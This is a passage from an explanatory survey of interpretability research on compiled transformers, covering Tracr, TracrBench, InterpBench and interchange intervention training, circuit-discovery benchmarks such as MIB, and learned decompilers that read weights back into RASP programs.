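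A RASP program can join two selections with "and" or "or", for example to select tokens that match in one variable or in another, but Tracr doesn't support this. A single head could compute "and" by adding the two score matrices. Positions that meet both conditions would score 2 and the others at most 1, and a start marker set at 1.5 would separate them. The same matrices fail for "or", which should treat scores of 1 and 2 alike. After the scores are multiplied by 100, a position with 200 takes essentially all the attention from one with 100. Lindner and colleagues prove that, outside some special cases, no other matrix works if the two conditions use separate variables. A programmer can instead build a combined variable whose values are pairs, but this takes many more dimensions. Lindner and colleagues still managed to compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper without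 combined selections.

### Squeezing the compiled network

Compiled networks have no superposition, so Lindner and colleagues tried to induce it by forcing them into fewer dimensions. They added a single matrix W that maps the original residual stream of D dimensions to a smaller one of d dimensions. Every layer reads from the small stream through the transpose of W and writes back through W. They froze the compiled weights and trained only W, to minimise

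L = L_out + Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²

Here L_out measures the error in the compressed network's final output, while hᵢ and ĥᵢ are the outputs of layer i in the original and compressed networks. The second term penalises differences between the two networks' intermediate steps.

The fraction program could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance, but it got worse below 6. To see what W had learned, the researchers measured how much the directions of the original variables overlapped in a version with 8 dimensions. The variables that matter for the answer, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `fraction`, mostly had dimensions to themselves. W had dropped the directions for the tokens a, b and c, since the program's output depends only on whether each token is "x". The positions were in superposition, sharing dimensions at angles other than 90 degrees. This fits what Elhage and colleagues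 had found in toy models, because each token has only one position, so the position features never occur together.

`tokens:x` and `is_x` also overlapped somewhat. They carry almost the same information, although `is_x` appears only after the first MLP. Earlier toy models had no steps that computed one variable from another, so this kind of sharing couldn't have occurred in them. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method of compression, gave a different result. It finds the directions in which the activations vary most, whether or not the task depends on them.

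The compressed network for the sorting program sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original compiled network (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues inspected the layers and traced the difference to the variable that holds each item's target position. The compiled network stores this variable as a category, with one direction per position, while the compressed network appeared to store it as a number along a single direction.

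Both networks seem to rank the items and then move them, so they may still agree at the level of the RASP program, but the labels are no longer right. A researcher who tried to change an item's target from position 2 to position 3 by switching off one labelled direction and switching on another would be intervening on an encoding that the compressed network doesn't use. The encoding changed even though training could only alter W and penalised differences at every layer. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback for adding compression to the compiler, since the original program is no longer an exact ground truth. They also see an opportunity to learn how networks tend to represent things, though two small programs provide little evidence.

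### TracrBench

Testing an extraction method properly takes many networks, and RASP programs are slow to write because the language has no loops over the input. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried to get language models to write the programs. They chose 121 tasks, mostly from suggestions by language models, such as sorting a list, checking for a palindrome or replacing each number with the next prime. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote 49 of the programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand. The compiled networks have up to 2.7 million parameters.

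A program counted as correct only if it ran without errors, gave the right output on 1,000 test inputs, passed Tracr's validator, and compiled into a transformer that also gave the right output on the same inputs.

Thurnherr and Scheurer used 20 programs as prompt examples and tested models on the other 101. With all 20 examples and five attempts per task, a later version of GPT-4 Turbo got 57 right (56%), and Claude 3 Opus got 46%. GPT-4 Turbo solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so most of its failures came from difficulty with RASP rather than with the tasks themselves. Thurnherr and Scheurer suggest that its training data contained too little RASP. It succeeded mainly on easy tasks, and its score fell to 0.29 out of 1 when they weighted each program by the number of RASP operations it contains. The models date from 2024, and the researchers expected later ones to do better.

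Most programs in the collection use between 3 and 10 RASP operations, though the longest uses 43. Some are simpler than their names suggest. The program that checks for primes contains a Python function that loops over possible divisors, but RASP treats the whole function as one element-wise operation. Tracr computes the function's result for every number in the vocabulary when it compiles the program, and stores the results in a lookup table. The network therefore does no division, and a correct extraction would be the table. The function as printed also counts 4 as a prime, because its loop stops before trying 2, so an extraction method that returned a correct test for primes would be wrong about the network.

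*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to train new, more realistic networks to follow 30 programs from the collection. Only 8 of the programs passed a check on how well the new network reproduced the computation.

### Later compilers

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops. Its compiler uses the same weights in every layer, so running another layer repeats the loop. For example, one of its programs works out whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones by passing a running answer one position to the right at each layer. On 1 0 1, it needs two layers to reach 1 1 0, where each digit shows whether the number of ones up to that position is odd.

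ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with lists of rules that include only the relevant variables. To check whether a string of five letters is a word, a table of all combinations would need 26⁵ entries, or nearly 12 million, while a list of rules needs only one rule per word. This made much larger programs practical. Shaw and colleagues compiled one that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Its variables have over 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, but its MLPs need fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions.

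Other work puts compiled algorithms inside existing language models. In *Tracr-Injection* (2025), Vergara-Browne and Soto trained a pretrained model to reproduce the internal representations of a Tracr network. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes a compiler that writes exact circuits into pretrained weights without training. Tracr's output would not work in many current models, because it requires biases in the MLPs, a fixed code for each position and no normalisation, and those models meet none of these requirements.

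### How much a test on compiled networks is worth

The usual objection to Tracr is that its networks look nothing like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of the weights and activations are zero, that no features are in superposition, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. Compression doesn't fix this, because a component that was entirely zero before compression stays entirely zero. Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers can't use such networks to tune a circuit-finding method. They instead train networks to follow the compiled program, as the next section describes.

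Compiled and trained networks may also use different algorithms. The parity program in ALTA can be written to work for strings of any length. When Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 20 bits, the networks could handle some longer strings but failed on those with more ones than any training example. A network would fail this way if it counted all the ones at once and had learned whether each count it had seen was odd or even. So training may rarely find some programs that a compiler can write into a transformer's weights.

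A high score on Tracr networks can therefore be very weak evidence that a method works. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect score on four Tracr programs, including the fraction program. The task was to identify which parts of the attention heads belong to the circuit, defined as those that make a non-trivial contribution to the residual stream. This is easy in a compiled network because the unused parts contribute nothing.

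Defenders of Tracr accept most of this but argue that a method's failure on a compiled network is still informative. Thurnherr and Scheurer say that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so compiled networks are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge an exception, which is that a method might depend on something that trained networks have and compiled ones lack. The sparse-autoencoder method, for example, normally compares inputs that use a circuit with inputs that don't. A Tracr network performs only one task and its circuit is always on, so the researchers had to adapt the procedure. If the method had failed, the missing contrast could have been the cause.

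Compiled networks are also useful for experiments that need certainty about the mechanism. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b" in different ways. The two networks' outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 strings of a's and b's up to length four, so any difference that a method finds between the networks must come from how they compute the answer. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) uses Tracr's labels to study how an explanation depends on the coordinates a researcher chooses. If one coordinate records "the previous token is A and this one is B", the researcher can read the answer from it directly. If two coordinates record these facts separately, the researcher must multiply them to get the answer, even though the network is the same.

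The best evidence that failures are worth investigating comes from the fraction program. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Arthur Conmy and co-authors, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from a network's output and removes the connections that make little difference. When ACDC removed connections by setting their activations to zero, it perfectly recovered the known circuits for the fraction program and for a program that reverses lists. When activations were instead replaced with those from another input, ACDC and two other algorithms failed to recover the full circuits.

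Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, worked out why. In the fraction program, the problem was the connection from the input to the working attention head. The head uses only the position information from this connection, and that information is the same in every input, so substituting another input's activation changes nothing. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information, and the network fails. The algorithms had correctly found that the connection made no difference under substitution, but the reference circuit was based on setting activations to zero. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of removal for the algorithms and the reference circuit, and adapted the other two algorithms to test individual connections as ACDC already did, all three recovered the circuits perfectly. Even though researchers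 knew the program, they had to decide whether finding the positions was part of the task before they could say which circuit was correct.

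## InterpBench: training a network to follow a chosen program

InterpBench consists of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow programs chosen in advance. Tracr calculates a network's weights directly from a program, whereas InterpBench finds them by gradient descent, as in ordinary training, with an added penalty when the network's internal steps differ from the program's. The resulting weights look much like those of an ordinary trained network, but researchers know which attention heads and MLPs should implement the program.

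### Swapping values between two runs

The training uses interchange interventions, the kind of replacement that the first section described with "France" and "Italy". A researcher runs a network or a program on one input, the base, but replaces one internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source. If the network follows the program, corresponding replacements in the network and the program should give the same output.

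Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a tiny example. The program has two variables, V1 and V2, which copy its two inputs, and it returns true only if both are true. The network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, which are supposed to hold V1 and V2. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes:

```
h1     = 0.45*x1 + 0.05*x2
h2     = 0.05*x1 + 0.50*x2
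output = h1 + h2 - 1
```

A positive output means true. The output is 0.05 when both inputs are true and negative otherwise, so the network always gives the right answer.

With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, swapping V1 makes it true in the program. V2 stays true, so the result is true. In the network, h1 takes its source value of 0.45 and h2 keeps its base value of 0.5. The output is −0.05, which means false. When both inputs are true, the network normally gets the right answer only because each hidden unit also picks up a little of the other input, which pushes the total just above 1.

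There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network agrees with the program on 26 of them, or 81.25%. This percentage, called the interchange intervention accuracy, measures mechanistic match. If the network agrees on every swap, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

The score depends on where the researcher looks for each variable. In a network with superposition, a variable may be spread over many neurons. The theory of causal abstraction that Geiger and colleagues later developed therefore includes distributed interchange interventions, which convert the activations to new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back.

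### Training on the swaps

Interchange intervention training (IIT) treats a failed swap as a training error. Let P be the program, N the network, V a variable in the program and Π(V) the part of the network that should hold it. Let Swap(M, b, s, V) be the output of model M on base b when V takes its value from source s. The loss is then

L_IIT = Σ Loss(Swap(P, b, s, V), Swap(N, b, s, Π(V)))

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs b and s, and Loss measures how far apart two outputs are. Only the network's weights change. Weights that come before the swapped part can receive two updates, one from the base run and one from the source run.

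In the example, one training step on the failed swap raises the 0.45 weight to 0.5012, the 0.5 weight to 0.5512, and the constant from −1 to −0.9488. It also slightly increases the weights on h1 and h2 in the final sum. The failed swap now gives about 0.13, which means true, and all 32 swaps agree with the program. The loss is still above zero because 0.13 is correct by only a small margin.

Geiger and colleagues designed IIT to help networks handle unfamiliar inputs. In one task, the input is four handwritten digits, and the first determines which of the other three to report. The training examples left out certain digits in certain positions. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 99% on the training examples and 0% on the omitted cases, while one trained with IIT scored 94% on the omitted cases. Another task concerned the logical relation between two sentences. Training on extra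 examples generated from the program made the network's answers very accurate, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low because it had learned the right outputs without the program's steps.

IIT falls short for building test networks because it never intervenes on the parts of the network that have no role in the program. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them assigned to the program. Suppose the assigned node outputs 3x + 2, the spare nodes output x and −x, and the network adds up all three. The network then gives the right answers, even when the assigned node is swapped. With base 1 and source 5, that swap gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, as the program requires. But swapping the first spare node gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, when the answer should still be 5. A circuit-finding method that reported this node would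 be right about the network, but the benchmark would count it as an error.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for such cases:

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, Swap(N, b, s, U))

Here U is a spare component and y_b is the correct output for the base. Swapping a spare component should not change the output, so any change adds to the loss. A third loss, Σ Loss(y_b, N(b)), measures the network's error when no component is swapped.

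The original procedure updates the weights three times for each pair of inputs, once per loss, and the strict loss tests one spare component at a time. Testing them one by one can miss a backup, a component that becomes active only when another is disturbed. For 69 networks added later, Gupta and colleagues combined the losses into one and swapped a random half of the spare components at once.

### The 86 networks

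GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and another 59 came from TracrBench. Tracr compiles each program into a network, whose outputs under the swaps are the targets for training a new network. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer. A compiled network usually has one or two, so some of the new network's heads are spare. Each compiled head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

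The programs include the fraction program from the first section, one that labels tokens as rare, common or frequent, and one that detects spam by keywords. Many of the programs only apply a function to each token separately, such as doubling it or taking its cosine, so there is little circuit to find.

The last network does indirect object identification, a task that researchers have studied heavily in GPT-2. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it should answer "Mary". The program finds the name that occurs twice, passes it on, and raises the scores of all the other names.

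Researchers had already found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 by hand, and others have used it as an answer key. Gupta and colleagues checked the circuit by replacing each component's activation with one from another input. This changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average for components in the circuit and 0.9% for those outside it, but some components outside had a larger effect than some inside. Replacing the first MLP's activation changed almost every answer, though the original analysis had not studied that MLP and the usual answer key leaves it out. *IBCircuit* (2026) still scores a new method against human-found circuits in GPT-2, and reports that the method beats ACDC on the indirect-object task but does worse on comparing numbers.

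### Checking the networks

Gupta and colleagues checked their 16 main networks in the same way. When they trained networks with IIT alone, spare components often affected the answers. With SIIT, most spare components had no effect, and none changed more than 9% of the answers. In 11 of the 16 networks, the typical component in the circuit changed every answer.

Other interventions give weaker support for the circuits. In the network that subtracts one running fraction from another, setting a typical spare component to zero changed 75% of the answers. The strict loss allows this because a spare component can contribute the same amount to every answer, and removing that amount makes the answers wrong. Zero is also an unreliable replacement value, for the reasons given in the first section.

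Replacing one component at a time with its average activation did little harm, but replacing all the spare components at once did more. The 14 classification networks kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The fraction network, whose answers lie between 0 and 1, gave no answers within 0.05 of the correct value and only 84% within 0.25. A constant contribution from the spare components can't explain this, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing. Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing so many components puts the network into states it never encounters in normal use. Even so, the spare components still have some effect, and the known circuit is most trustworthy under the kind of swap used in training.

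To test realism, the researchers compared the distribution of weights in one layer of the SIIT and Tracr versions of the fraction network with that of an ordinary network trained on the same task. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.16 for the SIIT network and 6.87 for the Tracr network. They also replaced the parts that ACDC rejected with averages and recorded how accuracy fell as ACDC rejected more parts. Over five programs, the results correlated with those of ordinary networks at 0.80 for SIIT and 0.57 for Tracr.

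These improve on Tracr, but two networks with similar weight distributions can be organised quite differently. Each InterpBench network also does only one task and has few features, so we can learn little about superposition from it. Gupta and colleagues left out sparse autoencoders for this reason.

### Testing circuit-finding methods

The researchers used the 16 main networks to compare several ways of finding a circuit:

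- ACDC, the algorithm from the previous section, removes a connection if intervening on it changes the output by less than a chosen threshold.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches components on or off, with a penalty for each one it keeps. An edgewise version applies the mask to connections.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing every connection, without making each replacement separately. It then keeps the connections with the largest estimates.
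- EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the original and replacement values. This takes more computation but usually gives a better estimate.

For a connection from one component to another, EAP estimates the effect as

(a − a′) · ∂m/∂v

where a and a′ are the first component's outputs on the two inputs, v is the second component's input, and m is the measure of performance. The gradient ∂m/∂v describes the slope only at the starting point. Suppose m equals max(0, v − 1), and a replacement moves v from 0 to 3. The true change is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. At five evenly spaced points from 0.6 to 3, the slope is 0 once and 1 four times. The average is 0.8, and multiplying by 3 gives an estimate of 2.4, which is much closer.

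Gupta and colleagues scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They then compared the methods' scores across the 16 networks:

| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
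| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

The effect size is the probability that a score drawn from ACDC's results is higher than one drawn from the other method's, so 0.5 means no advantage. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing and EAP. Earlier comparisons, based mainly on circuits found by people, had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. ACDC's advantage over edgewise subnetwork probing was statistically significant but tiny. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not significant, though with 16 networks this doesn't establish that they are equally good.

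EAP's poor result may be due as much to the networks as to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that the SIIT networks had very small gradients, which would hurt any method that depends on gradients. The gradients may be small because training continued until every swap came out right. They describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large language models. But if small gradients are a side effect of SIIT, a method could fail on InterpBench and still work on an ordinary network.

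Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used InterpBench to test CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components with a sparse linear formula. They counted the connections that had to be added or removed to turn each result into the true circuit. CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 such changes, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP, and took a third as long as EAP-IG. For all three methods, most errors were missed connections. CircuitLasso never intervenes on the network, so it can't directly distinguish causation from correlation. Its good score suggests that this distinction matters little on these networks, though it may matter more on larger ones.

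### Whether the results carry over to language models

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, ranks methods on models people actually use. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, chose four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so MIB scores a circuit by its faithfulness, or how much of the model's performance it preserves when activations from another input replace everything outside it:

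f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how much higher the model scores the right answer than the answer for the other input. C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

MIB measures f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combines the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better. The difference matters when a circuit outperforms the model, which can happen if the circuit omits components that work against the right answer. A circuit with an f of 1.5 at every size would have a CPR of 1.5, better than a perfect copy's 1, but a CMD of 0.5, worse than the copy's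 0. CMD is more relevant for program extraction because the program should reproduce the network's mistakes.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with SIIT on the indirect-object task, which allows a direct comparison between a known circuit and language models on similar sentences:

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
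|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG does well on both the known circuit and the language models, but otherwise scores on the known circuit don't predict scores on the language models well. Edge activation patching, which measures the effect of each connection exactly, is worse than random on the known circuit but the best method on GPT-2. Information flow routes, which looks for components whose outputs resemble the next component's input, equals one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but scores far below it on both language models. Chance may explain part of the disagreement, since there is only one known circuit, and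 Mueller and colleagues ran edge activation patching on fewer examples because it is slow. The scores also measure different things. A method can find a circuit that preserves GPT-2's behaviour but that GPT-2 doesn't use, and MIB couldn't detect this.

Later entries to MIB have improved the scores, but which methods are best remains unsettled. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, obtained more faithful circuits on several tasks, partly by favouring connections whose scores stayed consistent across resamples of the data. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with two others on twelve combinations of model and task, and the best method depends on the measure. JuntaLearner totals 9.1 on 1 − CMD, against 1.0 for another method, MAttr. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperform the full model.

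*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether InterpBench results carry over to language models. Geng, Zhang and colleagues ran four methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, on ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size to see how often the more faithful one reproduced the network's answers less well on new inputs. When the replacement activations came from other inputs, this happened in 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the language models. With zeros as replacements, the rates were 28.9% and 41.2%. Faithfulness is therefore a less reliable guide on language models than InterpBench would suggest. With replacements from other inputs, however, the preferred circuit was worse by less than two percentage points on average for every method.

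Geng and colleagues blame the replacements, which change the inputs to the remaining parts of the circuit. They took 100 cases in which the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score and restored some of the original activations outside the circuit. In 96 of those cases, the better circuit then had the better score.

The results also show the limits of judging a circuit by its behaviour. On all ten InterpBench networks, the circuits found by EAP-IG agreed with the network's answers at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did. On one network, the averages were 100% for the EAP-IG circuits and 97.8% for the known circuit. Some of these circuits may differ from the known one only in connections that carry nothing important. But in a language model, where the true circuit is unknown, a researcher couldn't use this measure to pick it out. This is one reason circuits extracted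 from the same model can disagree.

### From a circuit to a program

A method could score perfectly on InterpBench and still leave most of the program unknown. In the fraction network, the circuit runs from the input through an MLP to an attention head and to the output. A method can find this circuit without finding that the MLP detects the letter "x" or that the head averages over the tokens so far. A program that computed the fraction of tokens equal to "a" could have the same circuit.

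SIIT specifies which variable each head or MLP should produce, but not how the component computes it. Two networks trained on the same program could therefore differ inside a head and both be correct. An extracted program should match the chosen program at the level of these variables, but the chosen program can't be used to check finer details.

Interchange interventions can test a program only after someone has proposed it. MIB's second set of tests applies them to single proposed variables in language models, such as the carry in two-digit addition. In 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If the intervention replaces this carry with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, a model that uses the school method should answer 32.

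Mueller and colleagues searched for this variable with several methods, including distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in the activations where swaps best match the program. That method generally did best across the tests, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. But every method did poorly on the carry. Distributed alignment search matched the program on 65% of swaps in the best layer of Llama-3.1, and the results for Gemma-2 were no better than chance. The models may not use a carry, or they may store it in a form these methods can't find.

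## Networks trained to read compiled weights back into code

Tracr compiles RASP programs into networks, so researchers can generate any number of networks paired with the programs they run. They can use these pairs to train a learned decompiler, a second network that takes weights as input and outputs a program. Learned decompilers are a type of meta-model, the general term for networks that take another network's weights as input. Unlike a circuit, a decompiler's output must include what each head and MLP computes.

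A simpler way to decompile Tracr networks is to write a program that applies the compiler's fixed rules in reverse. Baker (2023) rejected this option in *Inverse Tracr*, a Cambridge master's thesis, because the program would work only on Tracr's output and be of little use on ordinary trained networks. Baker expected a learned decompiler to extend to other networks more easily because it is approximate, and there is little reason to train one if it doesn't.

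### Generating programs at random

Training a decompiler takes far more programs than people have written in RASP, so Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated programs at random in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*. Their generator starts with a pool of two variables, `tokens` and `indices`. At each step it picks one of five RASP operations, favouring those common in hand-written programs, fills in the arguments with randomly chosen variables of the right type from the pool, and adds the result to the pool.

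In the first phase, used variables stay in the pool, so it grows. In the second phase, the generator removes variables once it has used them. Most operations take several inputs and produce one output, so the pool shrinks until a single variable is left, and that variable is the program's output. A short run might go like this, with the second phase starting at line 2:

| Line | New variable | Pool afterwards |
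|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s1 = select(tokens, indices, <=)` | `tokens`, `indices`, `s1` |
| 2 | `v2 = selector_width(s1)` | `tokens`, `indices`, `v2` |
| 3 | `v3 = abs(v2)` | `tokens`, `indices`, `v3` |
| 4 | `v4 = tokens + v3` | `indices`, `v4` |
| 5 | `v5 = indices * v4` | `v5` |

This program is valid, but nobody would have a reason to write it. At each position, numbered from 0, it counts the tokens no larger than the position's number, adds the token at that position, and multiplies the sum by the position's number. On the input 3 1 2, it returns 0 2 8.

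Thurnherr and Riesen ran each program on test inputs and rejected those that made Tracr fail or that Tracr would compile incorrectly. They also rejected programs longer than 15 lines, and programs that combined two sequences element by element more than twice, since these could take minutes to compile. About 533,000 programs remained, each with 5 to 12 lines.

### Identical programs and equivalent ones

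Thurnherr and Riesen modelled their decompiler on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, but it takes weights as input instead of sound. Each input token contains the entries of one weight matrix written out in a row, followed by a few numbers for the matrix's shape, function and place in the network. A compiled network has between 8 and 42 matrices. The decompiler produces the program one token at a time, with four tokens per line, one for the operation and three for its arguments.

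The researchers tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, they gave it the correct program up to each token and had it predict the next. In the other, it continued from its own earlier output, as it would have to on a network whose program is unknown.

| Share of the 1,000 programs | Correct program supplied so far | Decompiler's own output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
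| Same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |
| Compiles without errors | 60% | 91% |

The paper's abstract reports the identical share from the first test and the equivalent share from the second. The figures relevant to practical use are 26% and 73%.

The decompiler produced more working programs when it wasn't given the correct earlier lines. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that it does better when it can build on its own predictions. For example, suppose a program defines two unrelated variables, A and then B, but the decompiler would put B first. When it continues from its own output, it writes B and then A, and the program works. In the other test, it predicts B for the first line, is given A as the correct first line, and predicts B again for the second, so the predicted program is missing A.

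Requiring decompiled code to be identical to the original is too strict, because some differences are harmless. In one case, one program had `abs(x)` where the other had `x if x > 0 else 0`. These differ only when x is negative, and here x was a count from `selector_width`, as in line 3 of the example above, so it never was. Tracr's lookup tables cover only the values that can occur, so both versions should compile to the same weights, and no decompiler could tell from those weights which one the programmer had written.

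Checking only that the outputs match is too lenient, especially with randomly generated programs. When Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 such programs on 1,000 inputs each, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, though only about 5% had exactly the same code as another. Some of the 47% of test programs that were equivalent but not identical may therefore describe a computation that the network doesn't perform. Thurnherr and Riesen compared only code and outputs, but one could test for this by compiling the decompiler's programs and comparing the new weights with the originals, allowing for a different order of dimensions.

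The decompiler may have memorised some of the programs it reproduced exactly. The test programs came from the same generator as the training programs, and the paper doesn't mention removing any that appeared in both sets. If 5% of programs have an exact duplicate among 10,000, a larger share probably have one among 533,000.

Thurnherr and Riesen also acknowledge that the decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, which would rule out using it on large models. They add that even a correct program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person some minutes to understand.

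### Compressed and retrained networks

Baker's thesis tested whether decompilation still works when the weights look less like Tracr's. It used a similar random generator and three kinds of network:

- Compiled networks came straight from Tracr.
- Compressed networks had a residual stream half as wide. Baker trained a compression matrix by the method in the Tracr paper, then multiplied it into the other weights, so that the decompiler received ordinary-looking matrices.
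- "Natural" networks had the same architecture as the compressed ones, but all their weights started at random. Baker trained them to reproduce the output of every layer of the Tracr network.

Many random programs give the same output for every input, so a compressed network could match such a program by learning a constant. Baker therefore kept only networks that agreed with the original on more than 90% of outputs and whose layer outputs were also similar to the original's.

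The decompilers used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained from scratch, and the largest had 774 million parameters. Baker cut the weights into blocks of up to 512 numbers and labelled each block with the kind of layer it came from. Each line of the output had one token for the operation, three for its arguments and one for the name of the result. Lines that don't depend on each other can come in any order, so Baker sorted them by how many steps they were from the input, and then alphabetically, so that each program had only one correct form.

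Baker trained a separate decompiler for each kind of network:

| Networks | Number in dataset | Tokens correct | Programs at least 50% correct | Programs at least 90% correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73.0% | 95.4% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4% | 87% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| "Natural" | 71,000 | 60.2% | 88.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Even on compiled networks, Baker's decompiler almost never got a whole program right, while Thurnherr and Riesen's did so for 26% of programs. Baker's programs were generally longer, at up to 15 lines, and a program with even one wrong token doesn't count as fully right. Baker's decompiler also predicted all the tokens at once, so it couldn't use earlier lines to predict later ones. Baker wanted to try predicting one token at a time but ran out of time. Baker doesn't report how many of the imperfect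 programs gave the right outputs, so there is no figure to compare with the 73%.

The decompiler's most common mistake was to miss a Map, an element-wise operation on a single sequence. A Map may share an MLP with part of another operation, which makes it hard to spot. In one typical example, the decompiler missed three Maps. A missing line also shifts all the later lines, and the scoring then counts them as wrong even if their content is right.

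Baker considered 60% on the "natural" networks impressive, and took it as a sign that transformers repeatedly develop the same basic components from random starting points. This conclusion needs a comparison with guessing, which the thesis doesn't provide. A decompiler that had learned only what typical programs look like would get many tokens right without using the weights. In Baker's two-line illustration, four of the ten tokens are either filler for unused arguments or the names of the results, which run v1, v2.

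The scores are consistent with a lot of such guessing. Predictions for "natural" networks were at least half right slightly more often than those for compressed networks, but far less often 90% right. It is also unclear how much of the decline from 73% to 60% comes from the weights being harder to read. The datasets shrank at the same time, because training each network took minutes, while compiling one took a fraction of a second. The decompilers for compressed and "natural" networks tended to memorise their training examples, and Baker couldn't tell whether compression itself or some flaw in the data lowered the accuracy.

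### The compiler's habits

A decompiler trained on Tracr networks could do well by learning how Tracr lays out weights, without learning anything about how networks compute in general. Tracr fits the number of dimensions and layers to the program, so a decompiler can infer a lot about the program from the sizes of the matrices alone. The developers of an ordinary network choose its size before training, so a decompiler can't infer from the size what the network learned.

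Baker's "natural" networks have this problem too, since they copy the layers of the Tracr network and have a residual stream half as wide. They also learn to reproduce Tracr's intermediate results layer by layer, which Baker notes is more constrained than ordinary training. A network trained only on examples could use another method, as the one-layer sorting networks in the first section apparently did.

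One way to test how much a decompiler relies on these habits would be to rotate the coordinates of a compiled network, which Lindner and colleagues point out would hide the alignment between variables and dimensions. The network would compute the same thing with very different-looking weights, so a decompiler that failed on it would have been relying on the alignment. Another test would be to run Baker's decompiler for compiled networks on the compressed ones, but Baker reports results for each decompiler only on the kind of network it was trained on. There is therefore no direct evidence that decompilers transfer even between different networks built from the same kind of program.

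The randomly generated programs may also share patterns that a decompiler can learn. TracrBench, the collection by Thurnherr and Scheurer, would make a good test because people and language models wrote its programs for a purpose. But both decompilers choose functions from a short fixed list. If a decompiler's list lacks TracrBench's prime-checking function, for example, it can't write the program that uses that function, however well it reads the weights.

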